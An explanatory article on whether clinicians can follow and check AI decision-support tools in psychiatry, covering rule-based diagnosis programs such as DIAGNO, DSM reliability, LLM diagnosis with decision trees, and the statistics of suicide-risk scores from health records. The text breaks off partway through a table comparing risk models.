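# AI decision support in psychiatric diagnosis and treatment: can clinicians follow and check its reasoning?

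## What psychiatric decision-support tools do, and what following and checking them means

Psychiatric decision-support tools give a clinician a diagnosis, a risk score or a treatment suggestion and leave the decision to them. Some run inside the electronic health record, and others are chat programs that answer typed questions.

A hypothetical 34-year-old woman comes to a clinic after two months of low mood, broken sleep and loss of interest in her work. She took an overdose at nineteen, and two years ago she tried sertraline, a common antidepressant, which did not help. Her psychiatrist might see outputs from three programs. One gives a diagnosis of "major depressive disorder, moderate". Another estimates a 2 percent risk that she will attempt suicide in the next 90 days, which puts her in the top 5 percent of the clinic's patients for risk. A third ranks antidepressants for her, with venlafaxine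 first and sertraline near the bottom. The psychiatrist can accept or reject each output, but needs a way to tell sound outputs from faulty ones to do that well.

### Rules, statistical models and language models

The oldest tools apply rules written by experts. The program takes answers to fixed questions (is the mood low, for how long, has there ever been a manic episode?) and returns a diagnosis or a next step. It can also print a rule trace, the list of rules it applied to the patient. *Explainable artificial intelligence for mental health through transparency and interpretability for understandability* (Joyce, Kormilitzin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the developers of DIAGNO-II, a psychiatric diagnosis program from the early 1970s, compared a decision tree with two statistical methods. They found no clear difference in performance and preferred the tree because its steps resembled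 the way clinicians rule diagnoses in and out. A similar present-day tool is the DIA-X-5, a computer-assisted research interview that a trained interviewer conducts. It covers eleven classes of disorder (*Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*).

To build a statistical model, a developer takes the records of past patients and fits a formula that links inputs such as age, earlier diagnoses, prescriptions and questionnaire scores to an outcome. The model's output is a number. In logistic regression, the simplest common form, the program multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results to get a sum *s*, and converts the sum into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s). With a dozen inputs, someone could repeat the whole calculation on a calculator, so the model is called interpretable. A deep neural network also turns inputs into a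 probability, but it uses so many layers of arithmetic that nobody can follow how it reached the result, so it is called a black box.

An internet therapy clinic in southern Denmark has piloted a statistical tool that uses the questionnaires patients fill out before their interview to estimate the probabilities of depression, panic disorder, social phobia and specific phobia. Beside each probability, the screen shows how uncertain it is and which answers raised or lowered it. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) studied the tool with the clinic's psychologists.

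Large language models (LLMs) take in text, such as clinical notes or a typed question, and produce text, such as a list of possible diagnoses with reasons. An LLM will attempt almost any task a clinician types in, whereas a statistical model does one task set by its developer. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, warn that an LLM's answers can change with the wording of the question, and that a fluent answer can omit an important alternative or build on a false premise. The model also generates the reasons as text, so a clinician can read them easily without knowing whether they describe what produced the answer.

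### Why psychiatric output is hard to check

A radiologist who doubts a program's finding of a lung nodule can look at the same image, order another scan or wait for the biopsy. A psychiatrist treating a depressed patient has no comparable biological test. In *Toward actionable biomarkers in psychiatry*, Khalsa, Barch and colleagues (2026) report that the field still lacks validated biological markers for sorting patients, and that drug trials mostly enroll people by symptom checklist. They contrast this with Alzheimer's disease, where the labels of two recent drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, include an instruction to confirm amyloid in the brain before starting treatment.

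Psychiatry uses written criteria in place of a test. The current American manual, the DSM-5-TR, defines a major depressive episode as at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, one of which must be low mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must also cause significant distress or impairment, and the clinician must rule out drugs, physical illness and certain other disorders. Someone has to judge whether tiredness after a bad month at work counts as a symptom, or whether the impairment is "significant", so a program that receives a "yes" for an item is relying on that person's judgment. Because the same symptom also occurs in several disorders, Joyce and colleagues treat diagnosis as probabilistic, with the clinician weighing how common a disorder is and how often it produces the patient's symptoms.

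Two clinicians who apply the same criteria to the same patient often disagree. For *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), researchers at eleven academic centers had two clinicians interview each patient on separate occasions, in their usual way and without knowing earlier diagnoses. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, the fraction of the possible agreement beyond chance that the clinicians reached, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

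| Diagnosis (adults) | Kappa | The trial's label |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 | Very good |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | Very good |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | Good |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | Good |
| Alcohol use disorder (one site) | 0.40 | Good |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | Questionable |
| Generalized anxiety disorder (one site) | 0.20 | Questionable |

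At the Houston site, the kappas and the share of patients with each diagnosis imply that when one clinician diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder, the other did too about 82 percent of the time, compared with about 52 percent for major depression.

The labels in the table are disputed. *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter that predates the results, objected to lenient standards and pointed out that researchers in another field of medicine had called kappas of 0.39 to 0.43 "poor". The averages also hide large differences between sites. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio.

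*The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial on the trials, attributes the poor results for depression to criteria that cover everyone from gravely disabled patients to people who never seek treatment, and to the anxiety that often accompanies depression. The trial researchers add that many patients meet criteria for several disorders at once. One clinician may list all of them while another attributes every symptom to trauma. Clinicians in the trials had only one interview and little information from anyone else, and a psychiatrist who sees the same patient for months may well do better.

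This matters for diagnostic software because developers commonly use clinicians' diagnoses as the right answers when they build and test it. If the psychiatrist and the program disagree about the 34-year-old, the disagreement alone doesn't show which of them is wrong. The diagnostic categories may also change. Veldmeijer and van Os (2026), in *Do we understand the real-world consequences of a future DSM?*, note that the announced strategy for the next manual includes a shift toward dimensional approaches, which grade symptoms by degree. Suicide attempts and recovery from depression are more reliable targets for prediction, since someone can at least check later whether they happened.

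### Readable, faithful, useful

People who ask for "explainable" software may want any of three things, and a tool can supply one without the others.

Suppose a diagnostic program prints its reasoning for a patient: six symptoms present, duration over two weeks, no past manic or hypomanic episode, therefore major depressive disorder. The psychiatrist reads the line about past episodes, asks the patient about it, and learns that at 25 she spent five days barely sleeping, full of energy and talking so fast that her friends worried. The patient had ticked "no" on the form because she remembered it as a good week. That history suggests bipolar disorder, which calls for a different treatment. The program applied its rules correctly to a wrong input, and the psychiatrist caught the error because she could read that input. Publishing every weight of a large neural network would not have given the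 psychiatrist the same chance.

An explanation is faithful if it states what actually drove the model's output. Post-hoc explanations may not be faithful, because a separate method produces them after the model has computed its result. The usual example is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how far it moved the output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) illustrates the problem with a case from criminal justice. A model uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Because both inputs correlate with race in the data, a second model built to imitate the first could use race and still match its predictions well. The resulting explanation, that the original model predicts an arrest because the person is black, would be wrong because that model doesn't use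 race.

In psychiatry, a tool might estimate a patient's suicide risk at 2 percent based mostly on how many appointments the patient had missed, yet list an old overdose first in its explanation. Most psychiatrists would find this explanation plausible, but that is not evidence that it faithfully describes how the model produced the estimate.

*Does it help the clinician decide?* Here the explanation matters only through what the clinician does with the advice, and there are four possibilities.

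| | Clinician accepts | Clinician rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Over-reliance in the strict sense means accepting wrong advice when one's own judgment would have been better, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice when one's own judgment is worse. By this definition, a psychiatrist who accepts wrong advice but would have made the same mistake without the program has not over-relied on it, because the advice left the patient no worse off. To detect over-reliance or under-reliance, a researcher has to know what the person would have decided alone, so most experiments ask for a decision, show the advice and then ask again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this design in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. They also found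 that 20 of the 22 used novices as participants, so most of what researchers know about reliance comes from people without training in the task.

An explanation can raise overall accuracy without helping clinicians spot errors. Suppose a tool gives correct yes-or-no advice in 75 percent of cases, and clinicians accept 70 percent of its correct advice and 40 percent of its wrong advice. They are then correct in 67.5 percent of cases. If a persuasive explanation raises both acceptance rates by ten percentage points, accuracy rises to 72.5 percent, even though clinicians now accept half of the wrong advice. If the tool were correct in only 40 percent of cases, the same explanation would lower accuracy from 64 to 62 percent.

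Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a similar pattern when 240 people judged used-car prices with advice that was right 75 percent of the time. Written explanations improved accuracy by making people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Pricing used cars is very different from psychiatry, but the result fits an older survey of the research, *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), which concluded that explanations rarely get people to agree with software when it is right and disagree when it is wrong.

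Wrong suggestions from a support tool can mislead clinicians. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using a support tool to diagnose autism were right 62.5 percent of the time when the tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0 percent of the time when it suggested a wrong one. Their confidence did not vary with the tool's accuracy, so how certain they felt would have been a poor guide to whether the tool was wrong.

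Asking clinicians whether they trust a tool also cannot establish whether they can check its reasoning. The Danish psychologists told Kelly and colleagues that the reasons for and against each prediction resembled their own clinical thinking, and that this helped them trust the model. The interviews show what makes an explanation plausible to a psychologist, but they did not test whether the psychologists would have rejected a wrong prediction. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot experiment with written patient cases, participants, mostly nurses, reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them.

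### Checking one patient and auditing a tool

The psychiatrist who found the forgotten week at 25 could check that one output because she had the patient in the room and knew what to ask. If the suicide score runs too low for men over 65, a clinician can't discover this in a single appointment, because it requires comparing the scores of hundreds of such men with what later happened to them. Finding that sort of fault takes an audit, a systematic check of a tool's inputs, logic and errors across many patients by someone other than the treating clinician. Baydili and colleagues ask for tests on patients from other institutions, separate results for subgroups, and continued monitoring after a tool goes into use.

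Auditors of a risk score usually report two numbers. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of patients flagged by the tool who have the outcome. The same tool can have a high AUC and a low PPV. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients will attempt suicide within a year, and a tool flags 80 of them along with 5 percent of everyone else. Its AUC could be above 0.9, but only 80 of the 575 people it flags will make an attempt, a PPV of 14 percent. The rarer the outcome, the lower the PPV, even if the AUC stays the same.

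An audit can show that 86 percent of the flags are false alarms, but a psychiatrist can't tell from it whether the flag for a particular patient is one of them.

### Does a high-stakes model have to be readable?

Rudin thinks developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes settings instead of trying to explain black boxes. She argues that if a post-hoc explanation matched the original model in every case, nobody would need the original. If it matched in only 90 percent of cases, it would be wrong for one person in ten, and the reader couldn't tell which people those were.

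Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, at least for data that come as tables with meaningful columns. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict re-arrest. It takes more than 130 inputs and does no better than a three-rule model based on age and past crimes. Long input lists also make errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, and the errors are independent, about 73 percent of 130-item forms will contain at least one. Rudin also describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, in which the choice of algorithm changed performance by 1 percent at most. Reading the models, however, revealed faults in the data, and fixing those faults brought significant gains. Questionnaires and coded health records resemble the tables she has in mind, but brain scans and free-text notes do not, and she was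 writing before LLMs made free text much easier to use.

The philosopher Alex John London argues instead that careful testing should count for more than a satisfying explanation, because medicine understands so few of its causes. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium has steadied moods for half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain. Convincing explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory to be false. London argues that choosing a less accurate model because people can read it means missed diagnoses. He adds that people may mistake associations for causes when they can read a model, and that an experienced doctor's judgment is also hard to inspect. He wants developers to prove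 a model's accuracy for each specific use, in trials against standard care, and to keep auditing it afterwards.

The comparison with drugs partly misses Rudin's point. She asks how a model reached its output, which is a separate question from how the world works. Nobody can fully explain how lithium works, but a psychiatrist knows what dose her patient takes and can measure the level in the blood. A black-box score may hide equally basic facts, such as whether someone ticked the wrong box on a form. London's argument is only as strong as the evidence that a given tool is accurate. For a tool that predicts recovery after twelve weeks of treatment, a trial could supply that evidence. It is less clear what evidence could show that a tool diagnoses depression accurately, because the clinicians who set the standard agree with each other at a kappa of 0.28.

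Joshua Hatherley and co-authors defend interpretability against the charge that it leads to deaths. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* concedes that post hoc explanations only approximate the model but argues that they can still make teams of clinicians and software more accurate. Justin Blackman reviews the debate and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation. The case against autonomous black boxes does not apply to decision-support tools, because a clinician makes the final decision. How well this protects the patient depends on how often the clinician notices that the advice is wrong.

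## Diagnostic rules that a clinician can read line by line

Clinicians are most likely to notice a mistake when a program consists of written rules, because they can check each rule against the patient. Some of the earliest computer programs for psychiatric diagnosis worked this way, before the DSM adopted its present style of criteria.

### DIAGNO and CATEGO

Robert Spitzer and Jean Endicott introduced DIAGNO, a diagnostic computer program, in 1968. Two psychiatrists who observe the same symptoms may still combine them into different diagnoses. Spitzer pointed out that a program removes this source of disagreement because it always reaches the same diagnosis from the same data. Researchers could then compare the mix of diagnoses in different populations without worrying that local diagnostic habits had produced the differences.

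An interviewer first rated the patient's symptoms, which gave the program scores for things like disorganized speech and social isolation. The program then went through a series of numbered true-or-false decisions. Each answer ruled out one or more diagnoses and determined which decision came next. *Computer Applications in Psychiatry* (Spitzer and Endicott, 1975) gives four of these decisions in English.

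Decision 11 tests for psychosis. It is true if the patient scores above 2 for delusions and hallucinations, scores above 3 for disorganized speech, or meets one of several other conditions. Decision 12 then checks the psychotic patients for a depressive illness. It requires an age over 25, a high score for depression, and no elation or visual hallucinations, among other conditions. For patients who pass, decision 13 chooses between two diagnoses of the time. "Involutional reaction" meant a severe depression that first appears in later middle age, and the program gives this label to women over 45 and men over 55 with no previous hospitalizations. It labels the rest "psychotic depressive reaction".

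Any psychiatrist can read decision 13 and object that a woman of 46 should not have a different illness from a woman of 45 with the same symptoms. (American psychiatry dropped the involutional diagnosis in 1980.) The printed rule is also ambiguous. It joins "woman over 45", "man over 55" and "no previous hospitalizations" with an "or" and then an "and", but lacks the extra brackets needed to show which applies first. FORTRAN, the language of the program, applies "and" first. On that reading, a 50-year-old woman with two earlier hospital stays has an involutional reaction, but a 60-year-old man with the same history does not. The actual code may well have had the brackets in the right place, but a reader can raise the question only because the rule is printed.

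DIAGNO agreed with clinicians fairly well by the standards of the day. *DIAGNO II* reports that the second version, tested on 100 patients, agreed with clinicians as well as clinicians agreed with each other. In *Can the Computer Assist Clinicians in Psychiatric Diagnosis?*, the third version and a therapist gave the same diagnosis for 65 of 100 patients. The paper's senior author, who also evaluated the patients, agreed with both in 56 cases. Clinicians often disagree about diagnosis, so this level of agreement is a modest standard to meet.

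Being readable did not make the decision tree less accurate. Spitzer and Endicott report that when Fleiss and colleagues compared the tree with two statistical methods, all three did equally well on new patients who resembled those used to fit the statistical formulas. On a sample from an entirely different population, the tree did better. A statistical formula picks up accidental features of the patients it was fitted to, whereas the tree's rules came from clinical knowledge and did not depend on any one sample.

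In London, the psychiatrist John Wing and his colleagues wrote the program CATEGO for their Present State Examination. In this examination, a trained interviewer questions the patient until each symptom can be rated against a written definition. CATEGO grouped the ratings into syndromes, combined the syndromes into broader categories, and assigned each patient a single class. The World Health Organization used it in a study of schizophrenia in nine countries. Because the same rules applied everywhere, a difference between countries had to come from the patients or from how interviewers had rated them.

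Most uses of these programs were in research. Investigators used the first two versions of DIAGNO to describe their samples and select subjects for experiments. But the third version, which could give 79 diagnoses, ran in a working records system that served hospitals in several states. Data entry was a problem for psychiatric records systems of that period. Staff had to fill out long forms, rarely had time to study the definitions of the terms on them, and often got no feedback. Spitzer and Endicott report that administrators liked computerized records best and clinicians liked them least, because the systems produced little that helped with patient care. *Routine on-line psychiatric diagnosis by computer* (1976) describes an attempt to make computer diagnosis part of ordinary practice by cutting the time clinicians spent entering data.

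Another reason busy psychiatrists left such programs alone was probably that they had usually formed a diagnosis by the time they finished rating dozens of symptoms. *Large language models for the mental health community* cites the half-century history of these programs as a reminder that the right information doesn't guarantee the right outcome for the patient.

### A depression rule, worked through

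Spitzer went on to lead the task force behind the DSM-III of 1980, which gave each disorder an explicit list of criteria. The lists in today's manual are therefore already close to being a program. The criteria for major depressive disorder fit into seven rules, all of which must hold:

1. At least five of nine symptoms are present.
2. At least one of the five is low mood or loss of interest.
3. The symptoms occur during the same two weeks and are a change from before.
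4. They cause significant distress or impairment.
5. No drug, medicine or physical illness accounts for them.
6. No psychotic disorder, such as schizophrenia, explains them better.
7. The patient has never had a manic or hypomanic episode.

If each symptom *s* is 1 when present and 0 when absent, rule 1 is *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₉ ≥ 5. Rule 2 is *s*₁ + *s*₂ ≥ 1, where *s*₁ is low mood and *s*₂ is loss of interest. The manual also sets conditions on individual symptoms. Low mood must be present "most of the day, nearly every day", and a symptom does not count if another medical condition clearly explains it (UpToDate, *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode*, 2024).

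A hypothetical 46-year-old bus driver has felt unwell for seven weeks. A psychiatrist goes through the nine symptoms with him and enters a judgment for each.

| Symptom | What the psychiatrist learns | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Low mood | Feels wretched every day from waking until about 2 p.m., then improves | Yes |
| Loss of interest | Still looks forward to coaching his daughter's soccer team | No |
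| Appetite or weight change | Eats normally, weight steady | No |
| Sleep problems | Wakes at 3 a.m. nearly every night and can't get back to sleep | Yes |
| Agitation or slowing | Neither his wife nor the psychiatrist has seen any | No |
| Fatigue | Exhausted nearly every day | Yes |
| Worthlessness or guilt | Tells himself daily that he has failed his family | Yes |
| Poor concentration | Loses track of his route most days | Yes |
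| Thoughts of death | None | No |

He has had two written warnings at work. His thyroid test is normal, he takes no medicines and he drinks little. Neither he nor his wife can recall any psychotic symptoms or any period of unusual energy. The middle column below shows the rule trace for these inputs. The right-hand column shows the trace if the psychiatrist changes only one input, deciding that his low mood does not last "most of the day".

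| Rule | Low mood = yes | Low mood = no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Five of nine symptoms | 5: met | 4: **not met** |
| 2. Low mood or loss of interest | Low mood: met | Neither: **not met** |
| 3. Same two weeks, a change | Met | Met |
| 4. Distress or impairment | Met | Met |
| 5. No drug or physical cause | Met | Met |
| 6. No psychotic disorder | Met | Met |
| 7. No manic or hypomanic episode | Met | Met |
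| **Output** | **Major depressive disorder** | **Criteria not met** |

Both traces are correct in that the program applied every rule properly to its inputs. They are also faithful explanations, because those rules and inputs alone produced the output. But neither helps settle whether the driver's low mood lasts most of the day. He goes to bed at 11 p.m. If his day starts when he wakes at 3 a.m., he feels low for 11 of his 20 waking hours, or 55 percent. If it starts when he gets up at 7 a.m., he feels low for 7 of 16 hours, or 44 percent. The manual doesn't explain how to count, and most psychiatrists wouldn't count hours anyway. They would listen to him and form an impression, and the program would receive a "yes" or a "no".

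The diagnosis depends on low mood because the driver has kept his interest in soccer. Without the low mood, he would fail rule 2 even if another symptom, such as a poor appetite, kept his total at five. But if he had lost interest in everything and also had a poor appetite, the psychiatrist could change her mind about his mood without changing the diagnosis. A program could easily test this by switching each input in turn and listing the ones that change the output. The psychiatrist would then know which of her judgments to recheck.

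Small disagreements about symptoms can add up to a different diagnosis. Suppose a second clinician sees the driver and has a 90 percent chance of matching each of the nine original judgments, independently of the others. The new judgments would have about a 69 percent chance of satisfying rules 1 and 2, compared with about 97 percent for a patient with seven symptoms, including both low mood and loss of interest. These figures are rough because real judgments aren't independent, but they suggest that clinicians who apply the same rules may disagree so often about depression partly because many of their patients are close to the threshold.

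The trace helps when two clinicians disagree. They can compare their traces, see that they differ only over mood, and ask the driver about his afternoons. The diagnoses alone would give them much less information about where they disagree.

Designers can also try to define the inputs more precisely. Spitzer and Endicott printed definitions of the technical terms on the back of their forms and made training films for the staff who used them. Measurement helps only a little. Of the nine depression symptoms, only weight change has a numerical threshold, which MDCalc's *DSM-5 Criteria for Major Depressive Disorder* gives as more than 5 percent of body weight in a month. Storing the evidence next to each judgment might be more useful, so that the trace reads "low mood: yes (wretched from waking until about 2 p.m.)". A colleague could then disagree with the "yes" without interviewing the driver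 again. Stored evidence would also help with rule 5, where "met" can stand for a full medical work-up or a guess.

### Rules drafted by a language model

Writing rules by hand for a whole manual takes a long time. One program based on the DSM-III-R, the 1987 edition, used 1,508 rules to connect 208 clinical findings with 257 diagnoses. In a 2025 system, an LLM drafts the rules by translating the diagnostic manual for the ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, into a logic program. An expert reviews and finalizes the draft. Separate software, called a solver, then applies the rules to each patient's information to determine which diagnosis follows. The system is meant to help clinicians verify diagnoses they have already made.

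A logic program is a list of statements such as "a depressive episode holds if the symptom count is at least 5 and the duration is at least 14 days". The solver applies them mechanically, so the same patient data always give the same result, as with DIAGNO. When a clinician asks an LLM for a diagnosis directly, the model may misapply a criterion for one patient and apply it correctly for the next, and nobody can look for the mistake in advance. If the LLM drafts a logic program instead, an expert can check the program for mistakes before anyone uses it on a patient. But any mistake the expert misses will affect every patient to whom the rule applies.

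Some mistakes would be easy to miss. The ICD-11 lists ten symptoms for a depressive episode, one more than the DSM, because it counts hopelessness separately. An LLM trained on a lot of text about the DSM might write an ICD-11 rule with nine, which would look normal to an American psychiatrist. Paraphrasing can also introduce errors. Macmillan's *Diagnosing Major Depressive Disorder*, a textbook table, shortens the first DSM symptom to depressed mood "most of the time". Someone who feels low for four whole days a week meets that description, but hardly meets the DSM's requirement of "nearly every day".

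Vague wording in the manual causes a different problem, because a solver needs exact numbers. For generalized anxiety disorder, the ICD-11 requirement is that symptoms last at least "several months", while the DSM specifies six. If the LLM fills in six, the rule becomes stricter than the ICD-11 wording, and if the expert changes this to three, that is also a decision the manual left open. A reviewer therefore has to compare each line with the manual and also decide how much of the vagueness to keep. Running the program on invented patients just above and below each threshold would help to expose these choices.

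Even a perfect set of rules would not settle the bus driver's case, because someone would still have to tell the solver whether his mood was low for most of the day.

### Language models that answer the questions

Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning*, took their rules from expert-written decision trees in the DSM-5-TR's handbook of differential diagnosis and had an LLM make the judgments needed to apply them. Dolan (2026) describes the procedure in *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions when used without structured guidance*. The researchers divided 93 vignettes from a DSM-5-TR casebook into a set for refining the prompts and a set for the final test. They used three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In one condition, they asked the model to list the diagnoses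 that applied to a vignette. In the other, they asked it a series of yes-or-no questions about the vignette, never for a diagnosis, and its answers determined the path through the tree.

The researchers compared the results with the casebook's own diagnoses. They measured PPV, the share of the model's diagnoses that were correct, and sensitivity, the share of the casebook's diagnoses that the model found. GPT-4o did best when asked directly. The last two rows of the table convert its percentages into approximate counts.

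| GPT-4o | Asked directly | With decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 76.7% | 70.9% |
| PPV | 40.4% | 65.3% |
| Missed, per 100 casebook diagnoses | 23 | 29 |
| Wrongly added, per 100 casebook diagnoses | 113 | 38 |

When asked directly, GPT-4o produced more wrong diagnoses than right ones. The trees removed about 75 wrong diagnoses for every 6 additional correct diagnoses that the model missed. Whether that is an improvement depends on which diagnoses it misses. If a psychiatrist is about to prescribe an antidepressant, overlooking bipolar disorder could do more harm than several unnecessary suggestions that she can quickly dismiss. GPT-4o's loss of sensitivity was small and not statistically significant. Across the study's six experiments, the loss was significant in four, and PPV rose significantly in all six.

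While refining the prompts, the researchers found that the models misread some of the questions in the trees. The models had trouble telling "substance use" from the side effects of medical treatment. They also misinterpreted "ego-dystonic". This term describes thoughts that a person experiences as unwanted and foreign, and it helps clinicians tell an obsession from a delusion. The researchers reworded the questions until the models interpreted the criteria correctly.

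These misreadings matter to anyone checking the output. If a trace contains the line "substance use: yes", a psychiatrist would take this to mean alcohol or street drugs, but the model might have answered "yes" because the patient's prescribed steroids were affecting his sleep. The path through the tree would still accurately show how the program got from the answers to the diagnosis. But each answer comes out of a neural network that nobody can read, and the psychiatrist can't assume that a "yes" from the model means what hers would. She would have to go back to the notes and answer the question herself, which is feasible for a handful of questions and easier than checking a diagnosis that comes with no steps. Sarma and colleagues scored the models' diagnoses, so their figures don't show how many wrong answers a psychiatrist would catch this way.

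Vignettes also make the task easier, because the writer of a teaching case has already interviewed the patient, picked out what matters and described it clearly. Sarma told Dolan that he would expect much worse performance with real patients, and that the team had not set out to build a tool for clinical use.

Language models have improved since GPT-4o, so the trees may now add less accuracy than they did. In *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) asked four newer models for diagnoses directly, without a tree, on a slightly larger set of cases from the same book. They found PPVs between 0.53 and 0.76, and the best model did better than GPT-4o had with a tree. But a direct answer gives the psychiatrist no intermediate steps to check unless the model also writes out its reasons.

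## Suicide-risk scores computed from health records

A psychiatrist can compare a diagnosis with the patient's symptoms even when it comes without reasons, but she cannot check a suicide-risk score this way. If a program puts the 34-year-old's risk of attempting suicide in the next 90 days at 2 percent, no interview can show that the true figure is 0.5 percent or 6 percent, because patients at all three levels may look and talk alike.

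### How developers build a score

To build a suicide-risk score, developers collect what patients' health records contained on the day of a past visit and check whether each patient attempted suicide within a fixed period afterward. *Applying Machine Learning Approaches to Suicide Prediction Using Healthcare Data* describes a model built this way from almost 20 million visits by about 3 million people in seven US health systems. Researchers found 24,133 suicide attempts and 1,240 deaths by suicide in the 90 days after those visits. The model's inputs covered up to five years before each visit and included age, sex, neighborhood income, psychiatric diagnoses, earlier attempts, emergency care and psychiatric drugs.

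The researchers fitted a logistic regression with a method called the lasso. An ordinary regression picks the weights that best match the past outcomes. The lasso picks the weights that minimize

prediction error + λ(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|),

where each *w* is the weight of one input and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, and those inputs drop out. Losing them can improve predictions. Ronald Kessler, a Harvard professor who helped shorten the suicide model of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), explains in Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) that accuracy rises as developers add variables, then levels off, and eventually falls.

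Once the model has been built, the score is easy to compute. Suppose a model starts every patient at −6.0 and adds 1.1 for a current diagnosis of depression, 0.4 for an antidepressant in the past five years and 0.6 for a recent emergency visit. A 34-year-old woman has the diagnosis, took sertraline two years ago and went to an emergency room with chest pain last month. Her total is −3.9, so her predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^3.9), or about 2 percent.

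The patient's overdose at nineteen adds nothing to her score, because it happened fifteen years ago and the model's inputs go back only five years. A psychiatrist who can see the list of inputs will notice the gap but still can't correct the score, because she can't work out how much to add for an old attempt from the model's weight for a recent one.

The outcomes in the data can also be wrong. Health systems identify suicide attempts mostly by diagnostic codes, which can be entered incorrectly. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, researchers who read the charts confirmed only 58 percent of the attempts recorded under an older coding system, but more than 90 percent of those recorded under the current one (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021, *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*). An attempt that the patient never mentions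 to a doctor has no code. Coded records also leave out most of what patients say, and some researchers now use LLMs to estimate suicide risk from discharge notes instead.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Clinics usually set a threshold and flag the patients who score above it. Suppose that 0.5 percent of patients will attempt suicide in the next 90 days. The score flags 50 percent of them (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 95 percent of everyone else (its specificity). In 100,000 patients, that gives these numbers:

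| | Attempt | No attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 250 | 4,975 | 5,225 |
| Not flagged | 250 | 94,525 | 94,775 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Only 250 of the 5,225 flagged patients make an attempt, so the PPV is 4.8 percent. The general formula is

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

To make half the flags correct without losing any sensitivity, developers would have to raise the specificity from 95 percent to about 99.75 percent.

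The 0.5 percent in this example is realistic. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide risk prediction* (Shortreed, Walker and colleagues, 2023) found that a suicide attempt followed 0.65 percent of visits to mental health specialists within 90 days, and a death by suicide followed 0.023 percent. A score that predicted deaths with the same sensitivity and specificity would be correct in about 1 flag out of 440.

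The flag in the example is still informative, because a flagged patient's risk is almost ten times the average. But it is hard to say what would make a single flag wrong. If the score puts a patient's risk at 5 percent and she makes no attempt, the score may still have been accurate. Unlike a diagnosis or a drug-interaction warning, a risk score can be judged right or wrong only across a group of patients.

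A psychiatrist can't learn much about the score from experience either. Suppose she sees 20 flagged patients in a year. If the score performs as in the table, there is a 38 percent chance that none of them will attempt suicide within 90 days. If a software fault made the program flag patients at random, the chance would be 90 percent. A year without an attempt would therefore be unsurprising in both cases. To tell whether the score was working, she would need about a hundred flagged patients and reliable information about whether each one made an attempt.

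Clinicians can match their response to the risk. If a flagged patient has a 5 percent chance of attempting suicide, asking about suicidal thoughts makes sense and takes only a few minutes. The flag alone does not justify committing the patient to a hospital involuntarily, because 19 of 20 such patients would not have made an attempt in the period the score covers. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Simpler models to identify suicide risk perform similarly to more complex ones* (2023) warns of harm if staff use predictions to justify involuntary holds, and adds that police welfare checks can hurt people in some groups more than others.

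### What a simpler model gives up

Rudin's claim that readable models needn't be less accurate has been tested on a large scale in suicide prediction. Shortreed and colleagues compared five models on 25.8 million visits by 3.1 million people, building the models on some of the patients and testing them on the rest. The simplest was a logistic regression with 100 inputs, already in use at Kaiser Permanente Washington. A larger logistic regression, a random forest (which averages the predictions of many decision trees) and a neural network used about 1,500 inputs, with much more detail about timing, such as how long ago a patient received a diagnosis. The fifth model, an ensemble, combined these three.

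The table shows how well the models predicted suicide attempts within 90 days of a mental health specialty visit, with the threshold set to flag roughly the 1 percent of visits with the highest risk scores.

| Model | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV | Average predicted risk among flagged visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, 100 inputs | 0.848 | 16.0% | 10.4% | 14.9% |
| Regression, 1,500 inputs | 0.850 | 18.1% | 10.4% | 16.0% |
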